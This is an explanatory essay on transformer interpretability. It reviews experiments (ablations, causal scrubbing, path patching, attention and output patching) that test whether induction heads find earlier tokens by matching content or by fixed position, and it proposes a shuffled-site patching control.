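Sharp induction attention appears when one head can read the other's output, both in a two-layer model and in a one-layer model whose two heads run in sequence.

Even if the block length varies from one sequence to the next, the block still repeats at a constant interval within each sequence. A capable model could compute that interval and use it to determine how far back to attend, without matching individual tokens. To rule this out, the spacing has to vary within a prompt. In BOS A B C D C A, the second C should attend one token back and the second A four tokens back, so no single distance works for both.

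*Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2025) uses another test in which distance doesn't identify the correct answer. The prompt contains five short "episodes", each with a unique cue, an anchor token that all five share, and a unique target. Random stretches of 200 tokens separate the episodes. The prompt ends with one of the cues and the anchor, and the model should predict the target from that cue's episode. Changing the final cue changes the correct answer but leaves all five targets where they were, so a model that read from a fixed position would tend to predict the same episode's target whichever cue was used.

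The study's four transformers, versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma with 7 to 9 billion parameters, mostly gave the highest probability to the correct target. Retrieval in these models therefore depends on content. Matching the anchor alone would select all five targets, so the models must also use the cue before it. Smaller peaks at the other four targets suggest that partial matches still attract some attention. Ablating the heads with the highest induction scores often spread the probability over several targets. Ablating random heads usually had less effect, although removing 50 or 100 of them sometimes disrupted the predictions too.

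### Blurring the addresses in GPT-2

GPT-2 small has 1,024 learned position embeddings, which an experimenter can edit without changing the tokens. Averaging them in groups of ten gives ten neighbouring positions the same embedding. The model can still copy after this change, and on a prompt that leads it to repeat a particular word, it gives that word a probability of more than 99 per cent, as it did before the averaging. Performance starts to break down only with groups of about 50 to 100.

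The main previous-token heads, 2.2, 3.3 and 4.11, also keep nearly the same attention patterns. This is surprising, since a head that relied only on these addresses couldn't single out the previous token among ten with the same address.

GPT-2 recovers the missing precision in much the same way as a model without positional encoding. Some early heads attend to all the visible tokens, which leaves information about position in the states. Among nearby tokens, head 2.2 then gives higher scores to later ones but reduces the current token's score, so the previous token scores highest. Head 4.11 combines the signals from several such heads into a much sharper pattern.

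Two further edits support this explanation. Blocking every fifth position from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3 changes the attention pattern of head 4.11, even with the original embeddings in place. Blurring the positional information just before head 2.2, instead of at the input, badly damages that head's pattern, but the same edit just before head 4.11 does little harm because earlier heads have already marked the previous token.

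Copying in GPT-2 therefore doesn't need exact positions at the input. This is evidence against an induction head that looks up an exact index in the original embeddings, and against a pointer that simply copies one of them. But the model rebuilds precise positional information in its early layers, which the later induction heads could use. The experiment also focused on previous-token heads and a few simple copying prompts, and didn't measure how the induction heads responded.

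### Scrambling one of several matches

When a phrase appears many times, an induction head has several correct places to look. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, repeated a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times and gave it to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. They compared four induction heads, all in layer 15:

| Head | Attention across the repetitions |
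|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly the most recent one |
| 4 | Roughly equal |
| 6 | Mostly the first one |
| 7 | Roughly equal, but also to tokens around the match |

The tokens are the same in every repetition, so a head that matched only on the preceding token would attend to every repetition equally. Heads 1 and 6 must use something else. They could use position, or they could use differences between the states in the first repetition and those in the later ones. These states differ because only the later repetitions follow an earlier copy of the phrase.

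Saanum and Schulz then scrambled the tokens in the third repetition. The same tokens still occupied the same stretch of the prompt, but their order no longer helped to predict the next token. Heads 4 and 7 almost stopped attending to that repetition. A head that attended to fixed positions would have kept attending to it, and so would a head that matched only one preceding token, because each token was still followed by another there, though usually the wrong one. These two heads therefore seem to use a longer stretch of context.

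A further test varied the distance to the correct match. Saanum and Schulz made three scrambled versions of the phrase and presented each one three times in a mixed order, such as 1, 2, 1, 3, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. In that order, each repeat comes two to four phrases after the previous occurrence of the same version. Head 7 initially spread its attention over all the versions, but after the third phrase it attended mainly to successors in the matching version. Saanum and Schulz suggest that the head learns during the prompt, perhaps from a prediction error. Matching on longer prefixes could explain much of the result without an error signal. The study is short and covers a handful of heads in one model, but its results are hard to explain with fixed-slot routing.

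### Measuring attention by lag

Position could still affect which match a head prefers, and a method from memory research can measure this. In a free-recall experiment, people study a list of words and recall them in any order. If someone recalls the tenth word and then the eleventh, the lag is +1. The lag-conditional recall curve shows how likely each lag is. For people, the likelihood falls gradually as the lag grows in either direction, and forward lags are slightly more likely than backward ones.

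Mistry and colleagues apply the same idea to attention heads. They show the model a random list of $N = 500$ tokens followed by an exact copy, and compute

$$S_l = \frac{1}{N - 2|l|} \sum_{s=|l|+1}^{N-|l|} a_{s+N,\; s+l}$$

where $a$ is now the attention score, which can be any number, instead of the final weight. $S_0$ is the average score that a token gives to its own earlier copy, and $S_1$ is the score it gives to the token after that copy. An induction head should peak at $l = 1$. Averaging over ten random orders keeps related words from distorting the curve.

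In GPT-2 models they trained on Wikipedia text, the scores of such heads usually declined over the two to four tokens after the match. This fits the evidence from Elhage and colleagues that some induction heads use tags describing several preceding tokens. Away from the match, scores also rose by about 0.003 per token toward the more recent end of the list. If these are the scores that enter the softmax, being 100 tokens closer multiplies a position's attention weight by about 1.35.

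However, these heads performed only weak induction. On the measure Mistry and colleagues use, perfect induction would score about 0.5 and uniform attention would score about 0.0007, which is also what their untrained model scored. The heads they counted as induction heads averaged 0.0024 after training on Wikipedia and 0.05 after training on a much larger collection of web text.

They also trained GPT-2 small on Wikipedia with its position embeddings multiplied by different factors:

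| Multiplier | Heads peaking at lag +1 | Average induction score | Recency slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.0010 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 0.0006 | 0.0034 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.0024 | 0.0029 |
| 1.5 | 15 | 0.0038 | 0.0045 |
| 2 | 13 | 0.0055 | 0.0053 |

All five models predicted text about equally well. From a multiplier of 0.5 upwards, stronger embeddings went with higher induction scores and mostly steeper recency, but fewer heads. Previous-token heads need positional information to write their tags, and stronger embeddings may help them write better ones, so these results don't show that the induction heads attend by position.

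### The next token after a repeat

Lag curves can also describe a model's predictions. Mistry and colleagues gave their models 500 random tokens followed by a repeat of the middle one, then compared the probabilities the models assigned to each of the other tokens coming next. During training, the probability of the token that had originally followed the middle one (lag +1) rose about tenfold. Ablating the heads with induction scores above 0.01, around 5 per cent of all heads, eliminated this preference. Ablating the same number of other heads in the same layers had a much smaller effect, especially in the models trained on web text.

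Bajaj and colleagues (2026) ran this test on base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9b. Most peaked at lag +1. The base version of Mistral peaked at lag 0, so it tended to repeat the current word, and both versions of Llama were almost flat. The peaks were often small. The base version of Gemma gave the next word a probability of 0.071 and the tuned version of Mistral gave it about 0.04, but the other models gave it 0.005 or less. An even spread over 500 words would give each word 0.002.

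The study averages results across 5,000 random word orders, which removes the effect of the words' meanings. Position still has an effect, because the repeated word always comes from the middle of the list and its successor is always 249 tokens back. The peak shows that the models favour the successor, but a head that always attends to the same slot could in principle produce it too.

The ablations connect the peak to induction heads more clearly in some models than in others. In the tuned version of Qwen, ablating the 50 highest-scoring heads reduced the probability from roughly 0.005 to 0.0002, while ablating 50 random heads left it at 0.004. In the base version of Gemma, ablating 20 random heads reduced the probability slightly more than ablating 20 induction heads, and ablating 100 random heads reduced it by 93 per cent, compared with 97 per cent for 100 induction heads. In most of the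 other models, random ablations raised the probability at lag +1, perhaps because some of the removed heads normally suppress copying.

The induction scores are also a problem. The study reports an average of 0.54 for the base version of Mistral, with a standard deviation of 0.06, and notes that most heads have similar scores. By the study's formula, almost every head would then give about half its attention to the token after the match, which is implausible because many heads have other functions. The scores can't be taken literally, but the ranking may still be informative, because the two kinds of ablation had different effects.

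Bajaj and colleagues also tested recall in a setting where the models succeed. The prompt contains ten lists of 14 letters. A copy follows each of the first nine, and the model has to copy the tenth. Without ablation, the tuned versions of Llama and Qwen assigned the correct next letter a probability of 0.98 and 0.97, respectively. Llama's probability fell to 0.28 when 50 induction heads were ablated, but only to 0.90 when 50 random heads were. Qwen's fell to zero with 50 induction heads ablated and was 1.00 with 50 random heads ablated. But ablating 100 random heads also reduced Qwen's probability to zero, so a large ablation can destroy the ability even when the heads are chosen at random.

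This task is a poor test of position against content. The same letters recur across the lists but are followed by different letters, so matching a single letter gives conflicting answers. Each list comes just before its copy, so the correct source is always about the same distance back, and a head that tends to attend that far back would have an advantage.

### Biases among several matches

*Beyond Semantics* places matches at different distances within a single prompt. Each prompt repeats an anchor token 3 to 40 times, usually with ten random tokens after each one, and ends with the anchor again. Every earlier anchor matches the final one.

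The models gave higher probabilities to tokens that had followed the anchor, wherever in the prompt they appeared, but the size of the increase depended on their position. Mistral's increases were larger for later tokens. Gemma's were largest in the middle of the prompt when there were few repetitions and at the end when there were many. In the test with five episodes, Llama, Mistral and Qwen generally retrieved later targets more strongly.

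Three models based partly or wholly on recurrent layers, which carry a running summary of the text forward, also showed peaks after the anchor. One of them, Falcon-Mamba, favoured early matches. So a peak at lag +1 doesn't prove there is an induction head, and a bias by place doesn't have to come from attention. Bajaj and colleagues (2025) used ablation to measure how much induction heads contribute in transformers. The table gives the fall in the average probability of the tokens after the anchor, in units of 0.00001. The first number is for ablating the heads with the highest induction scores, and the second is for ablating random heads. A negative number means the probability rose.

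| Heads ablated | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.4 / 5.0 | 1.9 / −0.8 | −0.3 / 0.9 | −0.7 / 0.1 |
| 10 | 13.4 / 3.8 | 2.1 / 0.2 | 1.6 / 0.3 | −1.3 / 0.1 |
| 50 | 18.1 / 1.7 | 6.3 / −0.5 | 7.5 / 2.5 | 1.7 / −0.3 |
| 100 | 22.4 / −0.2 | 5.9 / 0.0 | 7.9 / 3.2 | 1.5 / 0.7 |

Ablating induction heads lowered the probability more in 13 of the 16 comparisons. The three exceptions all involved ten heads or fewer. The effects are modest. Llama's probabilities in these prompts were around 0.001, and its largest fall was roughly a fifth of that. Induction heads contribute to the preference for the next token, but the averages don't show whether they also cause the bias towards early or late matches.

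### A preference among matches is not a fixed slot

A head can match content and still prefer some positions. Suppose its attention score is the sum of a matching term and a smaller positional term:

$$s_{ij} = m_{ij} + b(i-j)$$

Let $m_{ij}$ be 6 for a match and 0 for any other token, and let $b$ be 1 for recent positions and 0 for older ones. A recent match then scores 7 and an older match scores 6. With one of each, and ignoring other tokens, the recent match gets 73 per cent of the attention and the older one gets 27 per cent.

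If an unrelated token replaces the recent match, the score at that position falls to 1, and almost all of the attention goes to the older match. A fixed-slot head would still attend to the recent position and copy the unrelated token. To tell the two kinds of head apart, an experimenter has to remove the match from the favoured position, because both can show the same preference when every position contains a match.

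The results with scrambled phrases and changing cues fit a matching term plus a weaker positional preference. Bento's finding that strong induction heads have low coupling to RoPE also fits, since low coupling still allows a small positional term.

### Induction heads on ordinary text

The standard test uses random tokens, which remove almost everything a language model normally uses. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, an essay by a researcher who had worked at Redwood Research, argues that this limits what the test can establish, because a head might do something more complicated on ordinary text and use induction only when nothing else is useful. The author also reports finding heads in GPT-2 small that depend on distant context but have low induction scores, so the standard test would miss them.

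Translated text can test whether a head attends by position. Olsson and colleagues found a head in layer 7 of their 40-layer model with a high prefix-matching score of 0.85 on random tokens. When the prompt gives the same text in English, French and German, the head attends to the word in an earlier version whose translation should come next. If it attended at a fixed distance, its attention pattern would show a straight diagonal line. The line wanders because the head follows corresponding words, whose order and number of tokens vary between languages.

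This head's copying score is only 0.20, and attending to the right word doesn't always directly raise the probability of its translation. Olsson and colleagues suspect that later layers process the head's output.

Another of their heads matches categories. They gave it lines that follow one of four templates in random order, such as a month and then an animal, each with a number identifying the template. Just before the number on the line "January bird", the head attended mainly to the earlier line "April fish" rather than to "grey bird", which shares the word "bird". Across similar prompts, about 65 per cent of its attention went to lines with the correct template. Because the order was random, attending a fixed distance back wouldn't have found these lines reliably.

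Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found such approximate, or "fuzzy", matching in Claude Haiku 3.5. HeadVis is a tool for examining attention heads across a wide range of text. One head matches rhymes. At the end of a line of verse that finishes with "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream", although there is no earlier "gleam" to match.

Luger and colleagues broke the head's attention score down into contributions from pairs of features, which are directions in the model's states that represent recognisable properties. The largest contribution on the query side came from a feature for a vowel sound at the end of a line, and the largest on the key side came from a feature for a line break after a similar sound. The matching was approximate, but the output was ordinary copying, in which the head read a line break and made another line break more likely.

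They found other heads that match antonyms, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or words across languages. Some match the first item of one list with the first item of another. These heads use position as stored content, because being first in a list is a property of the item that stays the same wherever the list appears. A head that matches on this property can find the item at any index or distance, so it doesn't use fixed-slot routing.

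Luger and colleagues measure their induction score on ordinary text, where repeats occur at many distances. This avoids the problem of the fixed interval. But the score counts only exact token matches, so it works well for early heads that copy literally and underestimates the fuzzier heads in the middle layers.

### Why moving tokens can't separate routing from content

Any change to the text changes both where a head might attend and what it would read there. If the pair A B moves to positions 3 and 4 in the running example, the "after A" tag and the identity of B both move to position 4, so the key that attracts the induction head and the value it copies move together.

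If moving, scrambling or re-spacing the tokens makes the model's prediction worse, the output alone doesn't show whether the head attended to the wrong position or copied weaker information from the right one. Recording the attention pattern shows which happened, but not why the head attended where it did. When heads 4 and 7 in Qwen don't attend to a scrambled phrase, they may be comparing longer prefixes themselves, or earlier layers may have detected the mismatch and changed the keys these heads read.

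## Replacing where a head looks while keeping what it carries

Editing the text changes both where a head attends and what it copies. An experimenter can separate the two by overwriting either the head's attention weights or its values while the model runs. In the running example, BOS A B C D E A, forcing the final A to attend to position 4 should make the head copy D instead of B, even though no token has moved.

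Imposing an attention pattern on a head sets the weight it gives each position. This shows what the model does when the head attends to a position, but not what normally determines where the head attends. To learn that, an experimenter has to change the information in the head's queries or keys and leave its values alone. Researchers have tried both kinds of experiment on two-layer models.

### Attention written by hand

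Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replicated the work of Olsson and colleagues and wrote a comment published with their paper. Redwood replaced the heads' learned attention with idealised attention that follows simple rules. Each rule's score is the share of the loss difference it recovers. At 100 per cent, the model predicts text as well as with the learned attention, and at 0, the rule is no better than removing the head's contribution.

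Replacing the early head's attention pattern with exact previous-token attention recovered 99 per cent, so almost nothing is lost when the head always attends one position back, whatever the text contains. This result is consistent with all three hypotheses about the induction head.

The induction head was harder to replace. A simple rule that matches the current token against earlier ones recovered about 65 per cent of the head's usefulness, and allowing for longer matches raised this to about 75 per cent. The remaining quarter could come from a preference for certain positions, from approximate matches, or from work the head does that is unrelated to induction.

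These figures also measure how much a rule helps predict the next token, not how closely it matches the real head's attention. A rule can send attention somewhere the real head wouldn't and still score well if the difference rarely affects that prediction.

### What the queries and keys need

Causal scrubbing tests a more detailed hypothesis about a network. The experimenter replaces every activation that is irrelevant under the hypothesis with the corresponding activation from an unrelated text. If the hypothesis is right, the model should predict just as well as before.

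Researchers applied this method to a model with two attention layers, eight heads in each and no feed-forward layers. As in the models that Elhage and colleagues studied, position embeddings entered only the queries and keys. Heads 1.5 and 1.6 performed induction, and head 0.0 attended mostly to the previous token. They measured the loss on web text, at tokens where induction tends to help. When they computed the outputs of both induction heads on an unrelated text, the loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213. The percentages below give the share of this 0.053 gap recovered under each hypothesis.

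The first hypothesis was the standard circuit, in which the query contains the current token, the key contains what the previous-token head copied from one position back, and the value contains the attended token. Each later row keeps more of the real text.

| What the induction heads receive from the real text | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only what the standard circuit uses | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
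| Also the usual output of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also the real attention of head 0.0 and of heads that find copies of the same token | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| As in the third row, but for queries the copy-finding heads attend only to their own position | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The 51 per cent in the first row is direct evidence against fixed-slot routing. That test left the keys, values and position embeddings unchanged and took only part of the query from another text. A head that attended purely by position would have attended to the same place and scored 100 per cent.

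The first row is also evidence that the previous-token head attends by position. When testing the keys, the researchers took that head's attention pattern from the unrelated text and kept only what the head read from the immediately preceding position. This restored 79 per cent of the gap, even though the test also removed every other first-layer head's contribution to the keys.

Most of the missing information in the queries was another copy of the current token. Several first-layer heads attend partly to the current token and write a transformed version of it into the state, and the induction heads have learned to use that version too. In the second row, the first-layer heads took their attention patterns from the unrelated text, so they could supply this information only to the extent that they attend to the same relative positions on any text.

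The third row adds the two tokens before the current one. A head that can compare three tokens can score an earlier passage that matches all of them higher than one that matches only the last. Three positions were used because smaller sets lost some of the effect.

The last two rows concern heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, which attend to every earlier copy of the current token. A positional pointer would need heads like these to find the previous A. But when the researchers made them attend only to the current position, the queries still restored 97 per cent of the gap. These heads seem to give the induction heads the current token's identity, which they can get equally well from the current position. A pointer was already unlikely in this model because position never enters the values, so the heads have no address to copy.

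### A stricter measure of the same circuit

Averaging the change in loss across tokens can hide errors. If a hypothesis raises the loss by 0.5 on one token and lowers it by 0.5 on another, the average loss doesn't change and the hypothesis looks perfect. *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by averaging the absolute value of each token's change.

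Path patching treats the network as a set of routes from the input to the output. A hypothesis names the important routes, which receive the real text, while all the others receive an unrelated text. Let $L$ be the loss of the normal model, $L_H$ the loss when only the routes named by the hypothesis carry the real text through the induction heads, and $L_0$ the loss when no route through those heads does. The proportion explained is

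$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lvert L - L_H \rvert}{\mathbb{E}\,\lvert L - L_0 \rvert}$$

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used a two-layer model of the same design and measured all of the first 300 tokens in each web document, not only those where induction helps. Their percentages are lower than those from causal scrubbing, as one would expect from the stricter measure and broader text.

The standard circuit explained 28.2 per cent. Tested separately, its claims about values, queries and keys explained 64.1, 48.7 and 53.3 per cent. Adding the routes that pass through a first-layer head without leaving the token's own position raised the figure for values to 86.2 per cent and the figure for queries to 72.6. The figure for keys rose only to 55.8 per cent, because this version also cut off any token earlier than the one before the attended position. With all three changes, the hypothesis explained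 48.6 per cent.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call these "positional" hypotheses. The word refers to which tokens supply information to a route and does not imply that the heads attend by position.

The poor result for keys suggested that tokens further back mattered. Head 0.6 attends to several recent tokens, so it can tag a position with more than the token just before it. Letting queries and keys each use a window of three tokens raised the total to 55.2 per cent. As with causal scrubbing, three tokens was the shortest window that performed well.

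To find the rest, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked at the tokens on which the patched model did worse. Many were words such as "Newport" that had already appeared in the passage. They propose that head 1.5 also "parrots", meaning that it attends to and copies earlier tokens that are generally likely to be repeated, whatever came before them. Parroting depends on the identity of the attended token, which the standard circuit leaves out of the key. Allowing that token to influence head 1.5's keys raised the proportion explained to 73.5 per cent.

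Before adding the parroting routes, they checked this account on two subsets of the text. By their error figures, the hypothesis with three-token windows explained about 76 per cent of the effect where induction helps, but only 46 per cent where copying any earlier token helps. The same figures imply 44 per cent for the full text, rather than the 55.2 per cent they report for that hypothesis, so the contrast between the subsets is more informative than the exact numbers.

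In both studies, content matching looks more complicated, because the heads compare several tokens, read the same token through several routes, and sometimes attend to a word merely because it tends to recur. But all of this uses stored content, and none of the additions needed to raise the figures was a rule about distance or index.

But these tests could hardly have found such a rule, because swapping one text for another leaves the position embeddings unchanged. Every hypothesis therefore included them by default. If a head matched tokens and also favoured recent ones, the recency preference would count as part of whichever hypothesis was being tested, under either method. Testing for position would require giving the queries or keys position embeddings from other positions while keeping the tokens fixed, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did not do.

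They also point out that a high score shows that a set of routes is sufficient, but the set may not be complete. They give the example of a majority vote among identical voters, where any set containing a majority explains the outcome. Similarly, a head could have a redundant positional route to the correct token, and a hypothesis that left it out would score just as high.

### Patching the pattern or the output

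A more selective kind of patch takes the attention pattern from a donor run and leaves the target run's values in place. Write $\alpha_1$ and $V_1$ for a head's attention weights and values in the donor run, and $\alpha_2$ and $V_2$ for those in the target run. The head's unpatched output in the target is $\alpha_2 V_2$. The two patches replace it as follows:

$$z_{\text{pattern}} = \alpha_1 V_2, \qquad z_{\text{output}} = \alpha_1 V_1$$

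In this example, the donor is BOS A B C D E A and the target is BOS C E A D F A. An induction head in the target should attend to position 4 and copy D. In the donor it attends to position 2 and copies B. The pattern patch makes the head attend to position 2 of the target, so it copies E. The output patch supplies B, which doesn't occur in the target. Each outcome gives a different answer, so a single prediction shows which one occurred.

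Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, ran this comparison on looped transformers, which pass their states through the same layers several times. Their small models read a list of links between ten nodes and must follow the links for a requested number of steps. The donor is at node C, and its list contains C → D. The target is at node A, and its list contains A → B and C → E. Patching the pattern should change the target's answer from B to E, and patching the output should change it to D.

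Both predictions held in most cases. Patching the pattern of one second-layer head gave E 77.8 per cent of the time, and patching its output gave D 80.9 per cent. Wu and colleagues averaged these results over three models, which they chose because the models' intermediate predictions sometimes advanced by one link and sometimes by two. They counted only pairs in which both unpatched runs had correctly identified the current and next nodes. The figures therefore apply to models that were already performing the lookup, and other training runs might give different results.

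The second test used Ouro, a looped language model with 2.6 billion parameters. The prompt contains ten sentences such as "Alice passes the letter to Bob", and the model has to name the holder after eight passes. Wu and colleagues patched 16 heads in the fourth loop and kept all 256 pairs of prompts, whether or not the model had answered correctly. The third answer column below counts cases where the answer was the target's own content at the location selected in the donor.

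| Patch | Target's original answer | Donor's answer | Target's content at donor's location | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 252 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Pattern | 37 | 0 | 182 | 37 |
| Output | 5 | 240 | 7 | 4 |
| Values | 221 | 0 | 24 | 11 |
| Pattern of 16 other heads in the same layers | 251 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Pattern from the wrong loop | 137 | 3 | 0 | 116 |

The zero for the donor's answer in the pattern row is as informative as the 182. If attention patterns carried the donor's answer, it should have appeared at least occasionally. Counting errors wouldn't be enough, because in the last row a pattern from the wrong loop disrupted many answers but never produced the one that reading from the donor's location would give.

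Wu and colleagues chose these heads for their effects under patching and did not test whether they are induction heads. The lookup is similar to induction, because a head has to find the current node or person in an earlier record and read what that record links it to. But the task is different, and the models had special training for it.

### What a transferred pattern leaves open

The pattern patch confirms that routing and content are separable in a working model, but it doesn't show how the donor's head arrived at its pattern. The paired prompts have aligned positions, so the donor's location is the same slot in both runs, and in the small models that slot also holds the link from the same node. A head that attended by slot would therefore produce the same attention weights as one that matched the node.

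The sentences in Ouro's prompts were in random order, so their order didn't reveal the path and no fixed position regularly held the answer. Wu and colleagues replaced queries in Ouro with those from a run on the same ten rules but with a different starting person, leaving the keys and values unchanged. Correct answers fell from 251 to 2 out of 256.

The new queries came from the same positions as the old ones, so replacing them would not have affected a purely positional head. Attention in these layers therefore depends on what the queries contain. The replacement covered every head in three layers, but restoring the outputs of only the 16 selected heads repaired all 249 broken answers, and restoring 16 others repaired none. In the small models, restoring the selected head repaired 74.0 per cent of the broken answers, against 0.5 per cent for a comparison head.

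The query could contain the identity of the person to look for, or the position of the right sentence, which an earlier head found. Replacing the query removes both kinds of information, so it can't show which one the head uses. To distinguish matching by content from following a pointer to a position, we would need prompts that place the same rule at different positions, or a patch that permutes the stored states.

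Wu and colleagues also used pattern patches to study steering. With the rest of the model frozen, they trained a linear layer that steers it towards a different answer by changing the states before a loop. In Ouro, this raised the number of correct eight-step answers from 0 to 251 out of 256. Copying only the attention patterns of the 16 heads from the steered run into the unsteered one gave 248 correct answers. Copying only the values gave 0, as did copying patterns from an unrelated set of rules.

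The results were less clear-cut in the small models, where patching in the steered attention patterns raised accuracy on the next link from 39.2 to 61.6 per cent, compared with 99.7 per cent under full steering. Patching the two-link pattern into runs set to advance one link raised the share of two-link answers from 0.1 to 65.9 per cent. The reverse patch raised the share of one-link answers from 0.5 to 78.5 per cent. Attention patterns account for much of the choice between answers in these models, but the values and the rest of the state also affect whether a transferred pattern works.

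### Sending attention to a chosen position

An experimenter can also set the attention pattern directly instead of taking it from a donor. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this while testing whether language models can report changes to their own internal states. The prompt lists ten labelled words. Zou and colleagues either add a vector representing a concept to the model's state at one of the words or leave the states alone. The model must then give the label of the word whose state was altered, or answer "none".

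They found one or two heads in each model that help select the reported position, and call them router heads. These aren't standard induction heads, but they attend to the token just after the altered word instead of the word itself, much as an induction head attends to the token after a match.

In the redirection experiment, Zou and colleagues altered the word at candidate $i$ and forced the router heads to attend to the token after a different candidate, $j$. If $t_j$ is the position of that token and $T$ is the last position in the prompt, the new attention weights are

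$$\tilde{A}_{T,k} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } k = t_j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They did not change any values, so nothing happened to word $j$. A report of $j$ is therefore wrong, and the redirected attention is the obvious cause of the error.

As a control, Zou and colleagues also shuffled the labels. When the labels run from 0 to 9 in order, the model might have learned that the third slot is always labelled 2. Redirecting attention to that slot could then produce "2" without the model using the label in the prompt. If the third word is labelled 7 instead, a model that uses the label in the prompt should answer 7, while one that has learned a fixed label for each slot should still answer 2.

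The table averages results across digit, letter and number-word labels. The first two columns give the percentage of answers that named the redirected position by its displayed label. The last two columns combine ordered and shuffled labels.

| Model | Redirected position, labels in order | Redirected position, labels shuffled | Originally altered position | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 62 | 64 | 2 | 33 |
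| Llama-3.1-8B | 66 | 74 | 4 | 18 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40 | 32 | 28 | 31 |

Across all six label settings, the answer followed the redirected attention in 63 per cent of trials for Qwen, 70 per cent for Llama and 36 per cent for Gemma. In Qwen and Llama, shuffling the labels didn't weaken the effect. Redirecting attention therefore changes which position in the prompt the model answers from, and the model gives whatever label is there.

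The result for Gemma is much weaker. With ordered digits, Gemma's answer was the word that had actually been altered in 47 per cent of trials and the redirected one in 36 per cent. With shuffled number words, it gave the redirected position in only 20 per cent of trials and "none" in 40 per cent. Other components clearly contribute to the task alongside its two router heads. Zou and colleagues selected the heads in all three models using ordered digits alone, so the other five settings test whether the same heads matter under different labels.

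Patching head outputs gave a similar result. Zou and colleagues took the router heads' outputs from a run with one altered word. They took the outputs of 32 earlier heads, which influence whether the model reports any change at all, from a run with a different altered word. The model's answer matched the router heads' run in 38 to 40 per cent of trials and the other run in 3 to 5 per cent.

The shuffled labels rule out a fixed link between slots and labels, but two explanations remain. Earlier layers may already store each word's label in the token that follows the word, in which case the router head copies the label as content. Or the head may pass on a position, which later layers use to look up the label. Forcing the attention produces the same answer either way. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter could keep the redirected attention and replace the value at $t_j$ with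 one from a prompt where that word has a different label. If the head copies labels, it would then pass on the new label.

### Removing attention or output

Knockout experiments remove a connection without supplying a replacement. In the running example, the induction head gives position 2, which holds B, a weight of about 0.985 and the other six positions about 0.002 each. Setting the weight on position 2 to zero after the softmax removes B and leaves the head with almost no output. Blocking the score before the softmax also removes B, but the weights must still sum to one, so each of the other six positions gets a weight of 1/6. The head then outputs a misleading blend of BOS, A, C, D, E and the second A.

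Both versions should lower the logit of B, but so should an equivalent knockout in a head that always attends four tokens back. A knockout therefore tests whether the model depends on reading from position 2, but not why the head attends there.

Blocking a random position in the example is a weak control because it removes an attention weight of only 0.002, so it would have almost no effect whether or not the head matters to the task. A better control removes about as much attention as the main intervention does, either from another head or from the same head where the hypothesis predicts no effect.

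Ablating a whole head is cruder still, because it removes both routing and content. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on models that had learned to predict synthetic sequences from examples in the prompt. Setting the outputs of all induction heads to zero reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed above chance. Ablating an equal number of randomly chosen non-induction heads had a small or negligible effect.

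The control shows that removing that many heads does not by itself ruin a model. The result establishes that induction heads are needed for the task, at least in the two smaller models, but not whether they find their sources by position or content.

The pattern-preserving ablation that Olsson and colleagues used is more selective because it zeroes one head's output but keeps the attention patterns recorded in an intact run. In a model without feed-forward layers, fixing these patterns makes the rest of the computation linear, so the ablation amounts to subtracting every term that contains the head from the final logits.

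The gap between this result and the result of a full ablation measures how much the head contributes through later attention. The gap should be large for a previous-token head that writes tags, but also for an early head that supplies a pointer, since both contribute that way.

Setting an output to zero can also disrupt more than the function under study, because later layers may never have received a zero there. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compared different replacements in GPT-2 small, using prompts that end in a number and a hyphen, which the model usually continues with another number. Corrupting the input to head 5.6 with noise lowered the probability of a number from 88.1 to 82.5 per cent, but replacing that input with the one from a prompt containing a different number left it at 88.0 per cent. They suspect that this head helps the model recognise that the token is a number, whichever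 number it is, and that noise destroys this information while a patch from another number preserves it.

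## How a shuffled-site control works

When an induction head attends to the right position, its query has matched either the content stored there or the position itself. Overwriting the attention pattern can't show which, because it replaces the pattern the head computes. A shuffled-site control leaves the head to compute its own pattern and moves the stored states instead. The experimenter patches the same donor states into a target run twice, first at their original positions and then at one another's positions. After the shuffle, a head that matches content should attend to the matching state at its new position, while a head that matches position should attend to the same position as before and copy the different state now stored there.

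"Shuffled-site control" is a descriptive name that no paper on induction heads appears to use. The design combines parts of several published experiments.

### The procedure

Activation patching usually takes three runs (donor, target and patched target), and the shuffled-site control adds a fourth.

1. Run the model on the donor prompt and save its states at a set of positions in one layer.
2. Run the model on the target prompt without changing anything.
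3. Run the target again and write each saved state into the position it came from. This is the aligned patch.
4. Run the target once more and write the same states into the same set of positions in a different order. This is the shuffled patch.

If $\pi(j)$ is the slot that receives the state from position $j$, the two patches are

$$\text{aligned: } \tilde{x}_{j} = x_j^{\text{donor}} \qquad\qquad \text{shuffled: } \tilde{x}_{\pi(j)} = x_j^{\text{donor}}, \quad \pi(j) \neq j$$

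The condition on the right makes the permutation a derangement, meaning that no state stays in its own slot. Without this condition, the state the head needs might not move, and both hypotheses would then predict the same answer.

The two prompts need the same number of tokens, or "the same position" has no clear meaning. Dropping or inserting words changes the token count, so *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how language models recover from corrupted text, limits its patching to misspelled and replaced words.

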